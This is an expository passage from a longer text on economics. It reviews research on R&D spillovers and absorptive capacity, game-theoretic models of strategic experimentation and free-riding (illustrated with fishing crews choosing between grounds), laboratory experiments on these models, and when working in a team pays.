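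Cohen and Levinthal measured spillovers using the survey's scores for how well firms could protect new products and processes by means such as patents, secrecy and being first to market. They treated weak protection as a sign of large spillovers. Four broad industries had enough data for separate analysis, and in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where protection was weaker, the reverse of the traditional prediction. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the analysis included units that did no research, and Cohen and Levinthal did not consider it a direct test of their model. It is also only a correlation. They controlled for demand and scientific opportunity, but a promising technology could still attract both heavy research spending and many imitators.

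Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, studied industries in twelve developed countries between 1970 and 1992. An industry that lags behind its counterpart in the leading country has more to copy, so if research helps with copying, it should raise productivity growth more in industries that are further behind. Griffith and colleagues found that research mattered both for catching up and for new inventions. As Aghion and Jaravel note, estimates that count only the inventions greatly understate what research is worth to society. This evidence is also correlational, and countries that spend more on research may have other advantages that help them catch up.

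Huang, Ceccagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *IT Knowledge Spillovers, Absorptive Capacity, and Productivity*, studied a case where copying seems easy. The software company SAP runs an online forum, with about two million visitors a month, where IT workers help each other install and use business software. Huang and colleagues followed the exchanges for five years and related what firms' employees could learn there to the firms' productivity. Only firms that had already invested in related software benefited. Earlier investment mattered more when the knowledge on the forum was new, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts for knowledge that is hard to learn. However, the firms chose how much to invest and their employees chose whether to use the forum, so better management could explain some of the pattern.

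The strategy scholar Anne Marie Knott argued in 2008 that the effects people attributed to absorptive capacity were an artefact of limitations in earlier studies. Balsmeier, Fleming and Lück (2023), in *Strategic geography*, addressed this argument by using the deaths of inventors, which remove a source of outside knowledge more or less at random.

Their published study, *Microfoundations of Absorptive Capacity as Revealed by Inventor Deaths* (2026), covers 787 American patents for which one inventor died between application and grant while a co-inventor in another area survived. For instance, Daniel Lewin of Charlestown, Massachusetts, died in the September 11 attacks while he and Mark Tsimelzon of Sunnyvale, California, had a patent pending. Anyone could read the patent, but only people near Sunnyvale still had one of its inventors nearby. The researchers compared how often inventors at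 other firms in the two areas cited each patent over the next ten years, and examined whether experience in the same field made a difference.

An inventor within 20 miles had, on average, only about a 0.015% chance of citing a given patent. Balsmeier and colleagues found that experience in the field raised this chance by about 0.012 percentage points near the dead inventor and by about 0.075 near the living one. The additional benefit near a living inventor was more than three times as large for patents that spanned several fields as for those in a single field. This additional benefit almost vanished for people whose latest experience was more than five years old, so absorptive capacity seems to need regular upkeep.

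The deaths are good evidence that having a knowledgeable person nearby causes more citations. The evidence for the effect of experience is weaker because experience was not randomly assigned, as *Strategic geography* acknowledges. Experienced inventors may also cite more patents in their field for other reasons. In an alternative analysis that measures effects relative to how likely a citation already is, experience made about the same difference in both areas at 20 miles. This result fits Denrell and colleagues' model, in which own knowledge multiplies whatever is available to copy, but it also fits the possibility that experienced inventors simply cite more.

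Akerman and Holzheu (2026), in *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, come closer to varying a firm's own knowledge at random. They used Swedish records to find workers who died unexpectedly and had experience with particular products from earlier jobs. Losing a worker with an average amount of experience with a product made the firm about 27% less likely to start making it. This is causal evidence that firms need the knowledge their workers carry, though the study doesn't show whether the lost workers had been helping their firms copy others or develop their own products.

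## Waiting for others to try the risky option

A crew testing something new usually decides day by day whether to carry on. Each day without success makes it less hopeful, and so does each failure it sees on another boat. Since it also learns from other crews' results, it can leave the testing to them and join in only if they succeed. When every crew does this, the group learns slowly and may give up on a good option too soon.

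*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) develops the standard model of this problem. Its examples are health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug, and oil companies deciding how much to drill at an unexplored site. The "bandits" are slot machines, also called one-armed bandits, which fit the problem because a gambler can learn how well a machine pays only by playing it.

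### A safe ground and a risky one

Suppose each crew can fish a familiar ground, the safe option, or a distant one, the risky option. The familiar ground brings in 10 a day. The distant ground is either good for every crew or bad for every crew, and nobody knows which. If it is bad, it yields nothing. If it is good, a crew lands a catch worth 2,500 about once every 100 days, which averages 25 a day. The season has a 1 in 120 chance of ending each day, so at any point it lasts another 120 days on average.

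In the model's symbols, s = 10 is the daily payoff of the safe option, g = 25 is the average daily payoff of a good risky option, λ = 1/100 is the rate at which huge catches arrive on a good ground, and r = 1/120 is the rate at which the season ends. (In other applications r measures impatience, meaning how much less players value later payoffs.)

Every crew sees where the others fish and what they bring home. The first huge catch is a breakthrough that proves the ground is good, so all the crews fish there for the rest of the season. There are enough fish for everyone, so the crews affect one another only through what they learn.

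Until a breakthrough comes, the crews grow less confident. If they start with a probability p₀ that the ground is good, and have since spent T days there between them without a breakthrough, the probability falls to

p = p₀e^(−λT) / (p₀e^(−λT) + 1 − p₀).

Starting from 0.5, this belief falls to about 0.40 after 41 days without success, 0.27 after 100 and 0.233 after 119. If two crews both try, it falls to these levels in half the time, because each learns as much from the other's failures as from its own.

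At a belief of 0.40, a day on the distant ground brings in 0.4 × 25 = 10 on average, the same as a day on the familiar one. A crew that cared only about today's catch would turn back then, but a crew that looks ahead stays longer because a breakthrough would also increase the catch on every later day.

### How long the crews ought to keep trying

Suppose a lone crew with belief p is deciding whether to try the risky option for one more day. It gives up 10 and expects to earn 25p, so the trial costs it 10 − 25p. The chance of a breakthrough that day is p/100. A breakthrough would raise the crew's earnings from 10 to 25 a day for another 120 days on average, a gain of 1,800. The trial is therefore worth 18p in later earnings. The crew should stop when 10 − 25p = 18p, which gives a cut-off belief of p = 10/43, or about 0.233.

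If there are two crews, a breakthrough is worth 1,800 to each of them. The pair should stop when 10 − 25p = 36p, at 10/61, or about 0.164. Keller and colleagues give the efficient cut-off for any number of players N:

rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs).

| Crews | Efficient cut-off belief | Total days of trials before giving up | Chance of giving up on a good ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 119 | 30% |
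| 2 | 0.164 | 163 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.127 | 193 | 14% |

The last column assumes the season doesn't end first. A larger group should be more persistent because more crews would gain from a breakthrough. It should also be quick. The efficient plan sends every crew to the distant ground until the belief reaches the cut-off, and then sends them all home.

### Why they give up too soon

Self-interested crews don't follow this plan. At a belief of 0.20, a crew would give up 5 by running a trial for a day. The trial is worth 3.6 to that crew and 3.6 to its neighbour, so the pair would gain from it, but neither crew will run it because its own benefit is less than 5.

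This settles how the trials end, provided that the crews change grounds only a finite number of times, so that one of them is the last to try. If that crew fails, nobody will try again, and if it succeeds, it already knows that the ground is good and needs no more help. Its neighbours therefore don't affect its decision, and it stops at a belief of 0.233, as a lone crew would. The trials can't end any earlier either. At a belief of 0.25, a trial costs 3.75 and is worth 4.5 to the crew that makes it, so if all the others stayed at home, one crew would still go out.

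A group of any size therefore makes 119 days of trials in total and gives up on a good ground 30% of the time. Adding crews means that they may get through those days sooner, but doesn't make them more thorough. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* finds the same stopping point in a version with separate rounds, even if the players can coordinate through a mediator. (Crews that take endlessly many, ever shorter turns can get past 0.233, since no crew is then the last. And where a success is encouraging without being conclusive, a player may keep trying in order to get others to search later, which economists call the encouragement effect.)

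### Why the crews must swap roles

Crews not only give up too soon but also hold back at beliefs where even a lone crew would try. In a pair, each crew does best to try at any belief above about 0.36, whatever the other does. From somewhat below that down to 0.233, each does best to try if the other waits and to wait if the other tries. In this range, trials are strategic substitutes, as searches were in the one-finder game.

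Keller and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which each crew has a single cut-off, trying the distant ground at every belief above it and waiting at every belief below it. In equilibrium, therefore, the crews cannot divide the work in this range by both starting out on the distant ground, with crew B dropping out at a belief of, say, 0.35 and crew A carrying on alone as the pioneer until 0.233.

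Just before B is due to drop out, each further failure brings the crews closer to a long stretch in which A does all the trying. That stretch is good for B but bad for A, so a failed trial hurts B less than it hurts A. Another day's trial is therefore worth more to B than to A, and B would rather carry on than stop. Once A can count on B to carry on, A does better to wait. So A has to rest while B tries, and then return for the final stretch.

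With the numbers above, Keller and colleagues' equations give the following timetable for the most unequal of these equilibria if there is no breakthrough.

| Belief | Crew A | Crew B | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.355 | Tries | Tries | 30 days |
| 0.355 to 0.334 | Waits | Tries | 9 days |
| 0.334 to 0.233 | Tries | Waits | 50 days |
| Below 0.233 | Waits | Waits | Rest of the season |

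A can expect to earn about 1,662 over a whole season, and B about 1,714. A lone crew can expect 1,621, so even the crew that spends 50 days as the pioneer is better off than it would be alone.

In other equilibria the crews swap more often, which shares the burden more fairly and raises their combined earnings. A crew facing 50 days alone leaves the joint effort early, whereas crews that will share the later work keep trying together for longer. They still make 119 days of trials in total but finish sooner.

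The proof that players must switch roles applies to identical players. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) studied two players whose safe options pay different amounts. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player has a single cut-off, and the one with the better safe option tries the risky option less. They suggest that this helps explain why new technologies often come from startups rather than market leaders, which have more to lose by leaving their existing business.

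Swapping roles also requires the crews to know whose turn it is. If nothing distinguishes them, they may end up in the only equilibrium in which both behave alike at every belief. Each crew divides its time between the two grounds and spends less of it on the distant one as its confidence falls. At a belief of 0.30, each spends 16% of its time there. Together they complete about a third of a day's trials per day, compared with a full day's when one acts as pioneer.

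### How much of the gain free-riding wastes

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) calculated players' expected earnings with these numbers, which they also used in an experiment. The table adds the equilibrium in which all crews behave alike, calculated from Keller and colleagues' formulas.

| Expected earnings of each crew | Two crews | Three crews |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing of results | 1,621 | 1,621 |
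| Equilibrium in which all behave alike | 1,667 | 1,681 |
| Equilibria with role-swapping | 1,688 to 1,691 | 1,714 to 1,721 |
| Best equilibrium | 1,699 | 1,735 |
| Efficient level | 1,715 | 1,775 |

In the best equilibrium, all the crews try the risky option until their belief falls to 0.233, and then stop. This requires each crew to consider the others' past behaviour as well as the current belief.

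Sharing results could raise each of two crews' earnings from 1,621 to 1,715, a gain of 94. If the crews swap roles, each gets 67 to 70 of that gain, so free-riding wastes a little over a quarter of it. About 16 of the loss comes from stopping too early, which is the difference between the best equilibrium and the efficient level, and the other 8 to 11 comes from trying too slowly. When both crews behave alike, they lose about half of the possible gain.

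By contrast, free-riding wasted the whole gain in the volunteer's dilemma and in Rogers' model. Here, a crew that is still hopeful about the distant ground has good reason to try it for its own benefit, and its neighbours learn from those trials without having to persuade anyone to make them. Two crews trying at once learn twice as fast as one, so they aren't duplicating each other's work. A third crew increases everyone's expected earnings, but free-riding then wastes a larger share of the group's possible gain, between 35% and 39% with role-swapping.

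These sums are small compared with the 1,621 that a crew can earn alone, partly because the distant ground is attractive enough for a lone crew to explore it fairly thoroughly. Even a crew that knew from the start whether the ground was good could expect only 2,100.

### What people do in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and Klein had 100 people play this game in Sydney, in groups of two or three, with seconds in place of days. Each group played six games. In half of the groups, the risky option was equally good for every member, so they could learn from one another. In the other half, the computer drew the risky option's quality separately for each member. Players could still see what the others did and earned, but this gave them no information about their own option, so in theory they would behave like lone players.

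| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, separate quality | Threes, shared quality | Threes, separate quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial rate where trying is best whatever others do | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Trial rate where theory predicts free-riding | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Time with a single pioneer | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Changes of option per player and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
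| Average earnings | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The trial rate is the share of time that players spent on the risky option before they knew it was good. In the range of beliefs where theory predicts free-riding, players who could learn from others tried the risky option about half the time, while those who could not tried it more than three quarters of the time. Pairs had a trial rate of 0.51, almost exactly what would result if the two players took turns, with one trying the risky option while the other waited. In the best equilibrium, the trial rate would be 1.

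Players also seem to have taken turns. Players in pairs with shared quality tried the risky option 59% of the time. If they had chosen independently, exactly one of the two would have been trying it about 48% of the time, but Hoelzemann and Klein observed 63%. Players in these pairs switched options about four times as often as players in the other pairs. In a typical game, 29% of them followed a single cut-off, compared with 83% of players in pairs with separate quality.

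However, the free-riding that the theory describes does not explain the whole shortfall. Players with shared quality also tried less at optimistic beliefs, where a selfish player would gain by trying the risky option regardless of what the others did. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to free-ride but misjudged when it would benefit them. If so, the gap between the two kinds of group should still widen at the beliefs where free-riding is beneficial. In pairs it widened from 0.22 to 0.27, a statistically significant effect, but in groups of three it narrowed from 0.30 to 0.27. The evidence that players were free-riding for strategic reasons is therefore stronger for pairs, perhaps because three people find it harder to coordinate turns.

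The higher earnings with shared quality show that players used what they saw. Eye-tracking supports this, since members of these pairs directed 39% of their glances at their partner's results, compared with 14% in the other pairs. But the size of the difference in earnings is little evidence for or against the model. All the groups played the same six games, and the same random draws determined when a good option would pay. Luck in those draws could easily outweigh the expected gain for pairs, which was less than 100, because each success brought 2,500.

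In *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2016) tested free-riding in a simpler game with two players and two periods. In the experiment in their working paper, *Be My Guinea Pig* (2009), 52 people chose between a sure payment and three draws from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Each red ball paid $5. After the first period, both players saw the result of any draws and chose again.

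The sure payment was $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew the partner's. A player with $4 should always draw in the first period, and a player with $12 never should. For a player with $8, the best choice depends on the partner. If every mix of balls is equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so drawing in the first period costs this player 50 cents, but seeing the result raises the value of the second choice by about $1.25. The player should therefore draw if the partner has $12 and won't draw. If the partner has $4 and will draw anyway, three more draws add only about 14 cents to the value of the second choice, so the player should wait.

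Players with $8 drew 47% of the time when paired with a $12 partner and 22% of the time when paired with a $4 partner. As predicted, they drew less when they had a chance to free-ride. But more than half of those who should have drawn didn't, while fewer than a quarter of those who should have waited drew, so the main error was drawing too rarely. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to mistakes and somewhat pessimistic expectations about the urn, rather than to a dislike of risk. The mistakes cost little, about 75 cents for failing to draw and 36 cents for drawing needlessly.

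Kwon (2020) found the opposite tendency. In a modified version of Keller and colleagues' model, theory predicts that a group will generate no more information than a single player. The median subject produced almost exactly the predicted amount when alone but tended to produce more in a group. Subjects responded to the current belief rather than to what the others had done earlier, so they weren't rewarding one another for trying or punishing one another for waiting.

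Part of the disagreement may come from what the experiments measured. A group can generate more information than a lone player even though each member tries less. In one of Hoelzemann and Klein's games, when the belief was below 0.233, where nobody should try at all, members of pairs with shared quality still tried 51% of the time. Players with separate quality, who were in effect playing alone, tried 66% of the time. Together, a pair therefore spent about one second trying for every second of play, compared with two thirds of a second for a lone player. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kwon's median subject tried more in company than alone, while Hoelzemann and Klein's subjects tried less.

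Kwon's design also made the current belief very easy to work out, as Brütt (2025) notes in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, whereas Hoelzemann and Klein left subjects to judge it themselves. Subjects who read too much into a few failures would give up sooner in a group, where failures accumulate faster. Showing whether this feature explains the difference would require an experiment that varied nothing else. So far, the laboratory evidence supports the prediction that people try the risky option less when someone else will try it anyway, but not the prediction that groups stop exactly where a lone player would.

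### A free rider whom nobody notices

In all these games the pioneers know that others are learning from them. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) examines how much an observer can gain when the others search as if they were alone.

Their players choose among several options in every round, without end. Each option gives random rewards around an average that nobody knows at the start, and none of them is known to be safe. A player's loss in a round is the difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the option chosen. (Computer scientists call the total of these losses regret.)

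A player who relies on their own results can never stop exploring, because an option that did badly at first may only have been unlucky. Jung and colleagues show that any method that performs reasonably well on every set of options must keep trying each one, and the number of tries must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Under the best methods, the total loss has no upper limit and grows by roughly the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. If each doubling adds 5, going from 1,000 rounds to about a million adds 50.

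An observer can keep its total loss below a fixed limit forever by dividing time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, the observer uses the explorer's results to pick the option that looks best and sticks with it until the period ends. If the explorer has tried some option too few times, the observer makes up the missing trials before choosing.

The observer will sometimes pick the wrong option, and a mistake in a later period lasts longer. But mistakes become rarer as the explorer's results accumulate. Suppose the chance of a mistake falls by three quarters from each period to the next. Since the periods double in length, the expected loss from mistakes halves each time. The total expected loss is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … times the first period's, so it never exceeds twice that amount.

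The observer may not need to see the explorer's rewards. Choosing whatever the explorer has chosen most often so far also keeps the observer's total loss bounded, as long as the explorer is very unlikely to do badly over a long stretch. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already shown that a widely used method, which always picks the option with the highest plausible average reward, meets this condition. Jung and colleagues conclude that anyone watching a player who uses this method can keep their own total loss bounded by copying the player's most frequent choice.

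The total advantage grows without limit, but it is tiny per round. In the example above, the explorer loses an extra 50 over about a million rounds. That would hardly matter to someone choosing a restaurant, but it could matter a great deal if each unit of loss were a patient who received an inferior treatment.

The result also requires explorers who ignore the observer and keep exploring enough. Keller and colleagues' crews would not do this, since each would cut back its own trials if it could learn from someone else's. Jung and colleagues' theorem therefore shows what one free rider can gain from people who search anyway, but it does not establish how much searching would remain if everyone tried to free-ride.

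Finally, the simple methods work only if each option is equally good for everyone. When tastes differ, an observer can still keep his total loss bounded by combining the results of several explorers, if he knows their tastes and rewards and their tastes can be combined to match his own. Without that knowledge, observing may not help. A diner who sees where others eat, but not how much they enjoyed it, may have to try the restaurants himself, and his total loss can then grow without limit, as an explorer's does.

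## When others' trials increase one's own

In the last section, a crew with neighbours had less reason to test the distant ground, because somebody else might do it. Neighbours can also give a crew more reason to test it, because its trial may bring them out to the same ground, where their results will help the crew.

### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, first described this encouragement effect. In their model, players search more now to bring forward the information that others' later searching will produce. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for it. An extra trial must make others more likely to try the risky option later, and their later trials must still be useful to the player who made the extra one.

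The model in the last section fails the second condition, so it has no encouragement effect. A pioneer can bring the other crews back to the distant ground only by landing a huge catch, but that catch proves the ground is good, so the pioneer has nothing more to learn.

Suppose instead that a bad ground also yields a huge catch now and then. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives a numerical example with five players, restated here for the harbour. The familiar ground brings in 10 a day, and the season lasts another 120 days on average. On the distant ground, a crew lands a catch worth 1,800 about once every 120 days if the ground is good, an average of 15 a day, and about once every 600 days if it is bad, an average of 3 a day.

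A lone crew should give up on the distant ground when its belief falls to 0.455. At 0.45, a day there brings in 8.40 on average, 1.60 less than a day at home. The chance of a huge catch that day is a little under 0.5%, and such a catch would raise the belief to 0.80. A lone crew could then expect to average 12.70 a day for the rest of the season instead of 10. That chance is worth 1.51, less than the 1.60 the crew would give up, so it stays at home. A crew with four neighbours could expect 12.86 after a huge catch, because the neighbours would go out too and their results would soon show whether the catch was a fluke. For this crew the chance is worth 1.60, just enough to justify the trial.

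The effect is very small here. If all five crews behave alike and respond only to the current belief, they keep trying while it is above 0.450 instead of 0.455, whereas under the efficient plan they would continue down to 0.270. They also slow down so much as the belief approaches 0.450 that it never quite gets there.

Keller and Rady prove that, in this kind of model, every equilibrium in which players respond only to the current belief involves some encouragement but is still inefficient because of free-riding. Encouragement does make taking turns more attractive. When one success settles the question, the crew that makes the last trials alone is worse off towards the end than if all the crews had behaved alike. When one success doesn't settle it, crews that swap roles often enough can all be better off, including the one that makes the last trials. Encouragement also depends on impatience,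 and Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, find no encouragement among players who value later payoffs as much as present ones.

### Ruling out the wrong boxes

A failure on the distant ground discourages every crew because they are all testing the same thing. But if people know that one of several boxes holds a prize, each empty box makes the others more promising.

Von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2020), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, studied two players looking for a treasure hidden in one of four boxes. The first player can pay 300 to open a box. The second player sees what happened and can then pay 200 to open one. If either finds the treasure, both receive its full value.

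Suppose the treasure is worth 700 to each player, and opening a box costs the first player 300 and the second player 200. With four boxes left, opening one is worth 175 on average, which is less than either player's cost. If the first player does nothing, the second does nothing either. But if the first player opens an empty box, each of the remaining three is worth about 233, so the second player will open one. By paying 300, the first player therefore gets two boxes opened, which together have a 50% chance of containing the treasure and are worth 350.

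If the treasure is worth 1,000, a box is worth 250 from the start, so the second player will open one whether or not the first player does. Opening another box would add only 250 and cost the first player 300, so the first player waits. As a result, raising the treasure's value has halved the chance that anyone finds it.

| Value of the treasure to each player | First player | Second player | Chance of finding it |
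|---|---|---|---|
| Below 600 | Waits | Waits | 0% |
| 600 to 800 | Opens a box | Opens one if the first was empty | 50% |
| 800 to 1,200 | Waits | Opens a box | 25% |
| Above 1,200 | Opens a box | Opens one if the first was empty | 50% |

The first player's incentive depends on sharing in what the second player finds. As von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2019) note in a working paper of the same title, a self-interested player has no reason to encourage a partner who would keep the treasure. The effect is also weaker if there may be no treasure. If there is a 50% chance that one of the four boxes contains treasure, finding one empty raises the chance for each of the others from 12.5% to only 14.3%.

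Von Essen and colleagues had 430 people in Denmark, Finland and Norway play 32 rounds each, with treasures of 500, 700, 1,000 and 1,400 and a new partner every round. Some played the treasure game, and the others played a comparison game in which each of the four boxes always held a quarter of the treasure. Opening a box was worth the same on average in both games, but in the comparison game the second player learned nothing useful from the first player's box. If second players in the comparison game followed the first player's example, they probably did so out of fairness or goodwill.

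The table shows how often second players opened a box, calculated from the published estimates.

| Treasure | Treasure game, first player waited | Treasure game, first player's box was empty | Comparison game, first player waited | Comparison game, first player opened a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 69% | 10% | 17% |
| 700 | 41% | 89% | 7% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 94% | 70% | 83% |
| 1,400 | 69% | 92% | 86% | 85% |

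With a treasure of 700, an empty first box made second players 47 percentage points more likely to open one. In the comparison game, the first player's example raised that likelihood by about 25 points. The remaining 23 or so points are the effect of the information. This effect was between 19 and 25 points for all four treasures, but the theory that players are selfish and make no mistakes predicts an effect only at 700.

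That theory also failed to predict what first players would do. They opened more boxes as the treasure grew, with no dip at 1,000. Von Essen and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people care about their partners and make mistakes, but fewer when they have more to lose. They developed this model after their original predictions partly failed, so the experiment doesn't test it independently. Mistakes were common, though. About 20% of second players opened a box even after the first player had found the treasure.

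Overall, players opened boxes 63% of the time in the treasure game and 39% in the comparison game. Only the highest scorers in each role won a cash prize, which could have encouraged gambling in the riskier treasure game. But von Essen and colleagues found similar results in a follow-up with 54 people who were paid according to their points.

### Stopping together

Crews can also encourage each other by making their future trials depend on what everyone has done so far. Suppose they all agree to keep testing the distant ground until their belief in it falls to the efficient cut-off, and to stop for good if anyone stays at home before then. A crew that stays at home saves the cost of one trial but ends everyone's future trials. Each crew therefore compares the cost of its own trial with what it gains from all the crews' trials. If the crews are identical, this gives the same answer as comparing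 the cost of one trial with its benefit to the whole group, so self-interest leads to the efficient choice.

The agreement works only if the crews would stop going out after one of them stays at home. They would stop if their belief that the ground is good were below the lone crew's cut-off, since no crew would then want to test the ground by itself. But another crew may land a huge catch on the day one stays at home. If that catch raises the belief far enough, every crew will want to go out again, and the one that stayed at home will escape punishment.

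Hörner and colleagues prove that the crews can overcome free-riding if their payoffs also fluctuate continuously, around an average that is higher on a good ground. The crews can then get as close as they like to the efficient outcome, provided they can revise their choices often enough. With these payoffs, the belief moves up and down in small steps. Good news is common enough to make carrying on worthwhile, but a single piece of it is almost never enough to save a crew that stayed at home from punishment.

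If news comes only as huge catches, the outcome depends on how far one catch raises the belief. The crews can reach full efficiency only if a catch at the efficient cut-off would leave the belief no higher than the lone crew's cut-off. In the five-crew example, a catch at the efficient cut-off of 0.270 would raise the belief to 0.65, well above the lone crew's cut-off of 0.455, so in the best equilibrium the crews stop at 0.399. At a belief of 0.45, they still gain just over half of what they could by cooperating fully, whereas they gain nothing if they all behave alike and respond only to the belief.

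When a single catch proves that the ground is good, every crew will fish there from then on, so the crews can't punish one another after a catch. They can still get one another to try at full speed until they reach the lone crew's cut-off, but not beyond it. This is the best equilibrium mentioned in the last section.

Agreements of this kind are also fragile. If one crew stays in port because its engine has failed, and the others mistake this for free-riding, all the trials end. The players in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment took turns instead, and Hörner and colleagues note that nobody yet knows why they did not adopt the simpler and more profitable plan.

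Keller and colleagues found another way for crews to continue past the lone crew's cut-off, with each crew responding only to the current belief. The crews take turns that get shorter and shorter, so that no turn is ever the last. With the last section's numbers and a belief of 0.20, each of two crews loses 1.40 by making a day's trial but gains 3.60 from a day's trial by its neighbour. One crew will therefore go out for a day if its neighbour then goes out for about nine hours. The neighbour will do that if the first crew then goes out for another three and a half hours or so, and so on. Together, the turns take less than two days. A crew that skips its turn gains nothing, because the belief never falls to the level at which its neighbour is due to start.

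Below the efficient cut-off of 0.164, each turn would have to be longer than the one before, so the scheme breaks down. Above it, the crews can get as close as they like to the efficient amount of searching, but they search too slowly because only one of them is out at a time. Hörner and colleagues point out that crews must also be able to change grounds at any instant. If they can change only at fixed intervals, however short, some turn must be the last, and the trials again end at the lone crew's cut-off.

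### Hidden results

So far, every crew has seen what the others catch. Now suppose that crews can see where other boats go but not what they catch. A crew that finds the ground good will keep going back, so its neighbours will eventually learn of its success. But they no longer see each failure as it happens, which can keep them trying longer.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, analyse two players who take turns to choose between a safe and a risky option. Suppose two fishing crews can each choose between a familiar ground, which brings in 10 a turn, and a distant one. The distant ground yields a catch worth 40 on half of all turns if it is good, and nothing if it is bad. Each crew has one turn per round, and after each round there is a 50% chance that the season ends. Both crews start out believing there is a 46% chance that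 the distant ground is good. The first crew tries it and catches nothing.

If the second crew sees the failure, its belief falls to 0.30. It would then give up about 4.00 to run a trial worth about 1.50 to each crew, so it stays on the familiar ground, which is also best for the pair.

If the second crew doesn't see the failure, it still puts the probability that the ground is good at 0.46, and a trial costs it only 0.80. The first crew's next move will soon reveal whether that crew succeeded, so the second crew's trial matters for later rounds only if the ground is good, the first crew failed and the second succeeds. The chance of this is 11.5%. Success would then be worth another 10 on average, so the trial adds an expected 1.15 in later rounds. This is more than the 0.80 it costs, so the second crew goes out.

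Hiding results therefore leads the crews to try a bad ground twice when one trial would have been efficient. Their combined expected gain from exploring, compared with always fishing the familiar ground, falls from 6.1 to 4.7. The extra searching does not improve the outcome because the second crew has to choose its ground before it can learn from the first crew's result.

Hidden results also make it possible to bluff. A crew that has had only failures can go out again so that its neighbour will think it has succeeded and try the ground too. If the neighbour then has a success, the bluffer benefits. In the example, bluffing is worthwhile only at beliefs above about 0.38, so a crew that has just failed, with a belief of 0.30, won't bluff. Where bluffing is worthwhile, neighbours learn to treat persistence as weaker evidence of success.

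Renault and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their model, players make at least as many trials on a bad option when results are hidden as when they are public, though they always stop eventually. They also bound the number of failed trials before players give up, for equilibria in which players don't randomise and in which a player who sees the other choose the safe option concludes that all the other's trials have failed. If the players start out more hopeful than the lone player's cut-off, this number is at most twice the efficient number and no more than two below it. The revision slightly weakens the claim in the December 2025 draft, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, that searching would never fall below the efficient amount.

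For some payoffs and starting beliefs, the players come arbitrarily close to the upper limit of twice the efficient amount. But an equilibrium that meets both conditions doesn't always exist. If the players are very patient and a single trial on a good option is not almost certain to succeed, at some starting beliefs they must either randomise or draw less reasonable conclusions from each other's choices. Renault and colleagues' limits then don't apply, and only the comparison with public results still holds. The model also assumes that one success settles the question and that the players can't talk to each other.

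Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied players who cannot see each other's results but can talk freely. A player who has had a success has no reason to lie about it, because another player's use of the good option does no harm, but must still decide when to announce it. Heidhues and colleagues found that the efficient amount of searching can be an equilibrium if the players start out hopeful enough and a single trial is not too likely to succeed.

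Renault and colleagues describe an arrangement in which delaying disclosure can help. Each crew makes a fixed number of trials, more than it would make alone, and only then reveals whether it has succeeded. A crew must make the extra trials to learn the other crew's results, and if it gives up early it never sees them. Renault and colleagues exclude this arrangement from their main analysis because the threat behind it isn't believable. To keep its results from a crew that gave up early, the other crew would have to go on fishing the distant ground for ever, even if it had never caught anything there.

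## Working in a team or working alone

So far, the crews in the harbour have shared their discoveries but kept their own earnings. Members of a team share the reward too, so each gains when any of them succeeds. But if they have to divide the reward, each keeps only part of what their own work brings in.

### When two do better together

Suppose a crew is trying to design a better net. Effort e adds e to its chance of success and costs e², so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. Success is worth v. A crew working alone has an expected payoff of ev − e², which is highest at e = v/2, where it equals v²/4.

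Now suppose two crews work on one design. Their efforts add up, and if they succeed, each receives a share σ (the Greek letter sigma) of the value. An extra unit of effort brings the crew that makes it σv, so each crew chooses e = σv/2, whatever the other does. Each then expects

σv × (σv/2 + σv/2) − (σv/2)² = ¾σ²v².

This is more than v²/4 if σ is greater than 1/√3, or about 0.58. Working in a team is therefore worse than working alone if the crews must split a cash prize in half, since σ is then 0.5, but better if both can use the new net in full, since σ is then 1. The table shows both cases for v = 0.4.

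| | Effort of each | Chance of success | Each earns | Each would earn at the efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.20 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Team, value split in half | 0.10 | 20% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Team, both get the full value | 0.20 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Free-riding wastes a quarter of what the team could earn in either case. The difference is that two crews splitting a prize had nothing to gain from each other in the first place, since even perfect cooperation would only give them what they earn alone. When both can use the net, the team triples their earnings in spite of the free-riding. (This assumes that an outsider can't use it. If a crew could copy the finished net from the quay, it would have no need to join.)

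The share each member needs to make joining worthwhile falls as the team grows. It is 1/√(2n − 1) in a team of n, or 0.33 for five members. But if five members split a prize equally, each gets 0.20 and earns 36% of what they would earn alone, compared with 75% in a team of two.

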